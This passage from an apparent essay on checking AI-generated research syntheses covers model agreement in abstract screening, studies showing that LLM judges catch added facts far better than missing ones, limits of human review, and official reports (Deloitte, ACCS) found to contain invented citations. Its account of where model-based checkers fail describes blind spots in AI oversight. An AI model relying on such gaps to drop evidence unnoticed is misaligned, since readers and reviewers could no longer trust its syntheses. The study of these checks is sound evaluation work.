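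The two recall columns cover different abstracts, so the higher recall under full agreement may not mean that requiring agreement improves recall. The figures for full agreement leave out the 15 to 43 percent of abstracts on which the models disagreed, which probably include many of the hardest. Suppose a review has 100 eligible studies, and the models all agree on 80 of them, accepting 76 and wrongly rejecting four. The reported recall is 95 percent. The review keeps 96 studies if a person then judges the other 20 correctly, but only 76 if the software drops every disputed abstract.

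The greater risk is that all the models wrongly reject a study, because nobody looks at it again. In the set of 173 abstracts, the published figures imply that the three models agreed on about 27 eligible studies and wrongly rejected four of them. To guard against this, Hilkenmeier and colleagues have people screen 10 to 20 percent of the abstracts first, and abandon the method if the models do badly on them. This check works best when the sample contains many eligible studies. With a small sample, it has the same weakness as the audits of AutoAnalysis.

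### Why a second model misses what is missing

Second models are much better at finding false additions than at finding omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations, which many clinics now have AI write from recordings. They checked the notes against the transcripts, then made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one fact. A GPT-family model with reasoning turned off scored the checked notes and the flawed copies against the transcripts.

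Across eight ways of asking, the model scored the flawed note lower than the unflawed version 79 to 94 percent of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, counting ties as half. When the flaw was a missing fact, it did so only 50 to 63 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). In real use, the checker has only one version of the note to score. The version of the checker that did best in the paired test flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, so its flags were nearly useless, even though it combined eight separate scores for each note. A Gemini-family model did somewhat better with one of the prompts, flagging about 20 percent of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6 percent of the complete ones.

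Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "Is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check. They got better results when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the complete notes. Another flagged 36.9 and 6.2 percent, missing almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. Both did badly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. The companion audit, *One note in three* (2026), concludes that finding such failures remains mainly a job for human reviewers.

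Outside medicine, *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) also found that removed information was harder to detect than other errors. Missing or implicit information was the most common explanation for its detector's mistakes, accounting for 73 of 163.

Checking for dropped sources should be easier than checking a medical note, because the search results already list the sources. A second model could check whether the synthesis used each retrieved report and, if not, why. This wouldn't reveal reports that the search missed.

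### What human readers notice

People miss many errors too, but they don't seem to miss omissions more often than false statements. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the false statements and about the same share of the omissions. If two physicians each caught 30 percent of the errors independently, together they would catch 51 percent.

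These were short messages about patients. A synthesis of 40 papers is probably harder to check for omissions, because a reader would have to know the papers or look them up. No similar experiment seems to have tested whether readers checking an AI synthesis of research notice that studies have been deliberately removed.

A polished summary may also make readers less suspicious. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), experts compared summaries by people and by models. One sign that made them suspect a model had written a summary was an "absence of errors and omissions". A particular summary could indeed be accurate and complete, but readers who take fluent writing as a sign of completeness have less reason to search for missing studies. The *MetaSyn* research agents produced some of the best-organized reports but listed the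 fewest studies.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Most knew that AI output can contain mistakes, and many said they check it, for example by comparing an answer with other online sources. The survey did not measure how many errors they find. Comparing sources can mislead if the other pages all repeat one original report.

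Psychologists call this the illusion of consensus. In a 2019 paper of that name, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found that people were about as confident in a claim when several articles relied on the same primary source as when each article had its own. A reader could make the same mistake as a model with the nine reports of the Sydney trial. If the synthesis includes the phrase "twelve reports agree" and the reader counts twelve pieces of evidence, the human check has missed the error.

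Human and model errors can therefore correlate, so a human reader isn't automatically an independent check. Catching false consensus probably depends more on whether the reader sees where each report's data came from than on whether the reader is a person or a model.

### Errors in official reports

In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page plan for its health workforce, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. About six months later, the local news outlet The Independent found that the plan had at least four citations to papers that apparently didn't exist. Its article *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported that two of them supported claims about costs, including the claim that financial incentives to keep staff cost less than recruiting and training new employees. Martha MacLeod,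 a nursing researcher named as a coauthor of the paper cited for that claim, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one.

Deloitte told Fortune that AI had not written the report but "was selectively used to support a small number of research citations" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). The firm also said the corrections did not affect its findings. The recommendations may be sound, but the nonexistent papers can't support them. The province asked Deloitte to review the entire plan, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*.

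A similar case a few months earlier involved a report on the welfare system that Deloitte's Australian firm wrote and the Australian government published in July 2025. An academic named Rudge noticed that the report attributed a book to a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. He had never heard of the book, and it did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A newspaper reported the errors in late August, and Deloitte replaced the report with a version dated September 26, according to Fortune (2025). The corrected version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service, and Deloitte refunded part of the fee.

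Errors in another Australian report took about a year to come to light. The report evaluated technology for checking people's ages online, and the government published it in 2025, before its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect. The government said the regulator was considering the findings, along with other evidence, in its guidance to platforms. The British organization that wrote the report, the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), tested existing products itself, but one chapter relied on academic papers about newer methods.

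In 2026, a submission to a Senate inquiry pointed out at least two faulty citations in a report on Australia's social media ban for children. The Guardian then found six in the same part of the report, according to Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026). Some identifiers led to no paper or to the wrong one. ACCS first denied using AI, then said it had used ChatGPT to rewrite and shorten some paragraphs but not to produce content or citations. It sent The Guardian a list of corrected references, which also contained errors.

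One academic whose work ACCS cited confirmed that the report had summarized the paper incorrectly and listed a lead author who was never involved. The incorrect summary is the more serious error in a synthesis because it misstates the evidence, and someone who only looked up the paper's title would have missed it. Since most of the report rests on ACCS's own tests, its main findings may not depend on these citations.

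### Why invented citations dominate the record

Outsiders found the errors in all three reports after publication, and in each case they started with something they could look up. An invented citation is easy to prove false once someone searches for it or asks the supposed author. But a dropped study leaves nothing on the page to check, so finding one requires knowing the literature or repeating the search.

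*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes the same bias in user reports. The AI errors students described were mostly invented citations and facts, and the study attributes this to how easily students can verify them rather than how often they occur.

Researchers can check for invented citations across thousands of papers. An analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted at three computer science conferences found that 2.6 percent of the 2025 papers had at least one citation that seemed to be invented, up from about 0.3 percent in 2024, according to Nature (2026). Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026) reports that the Guardian found at least 39 submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries with invented references or incorrect descriptions of research. Counting dropped studies on this scale would require a list of the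 studies each paper should have included, which exists only where reviewers have already compiled one.

A synthesis can pass a full citation check even if it omits most of the evidence. A fact-checker who looked up every article on one of GPT-5.4's lists in *MetaSyn* would find that each one exists, but could not tell from the list how many others are missing.
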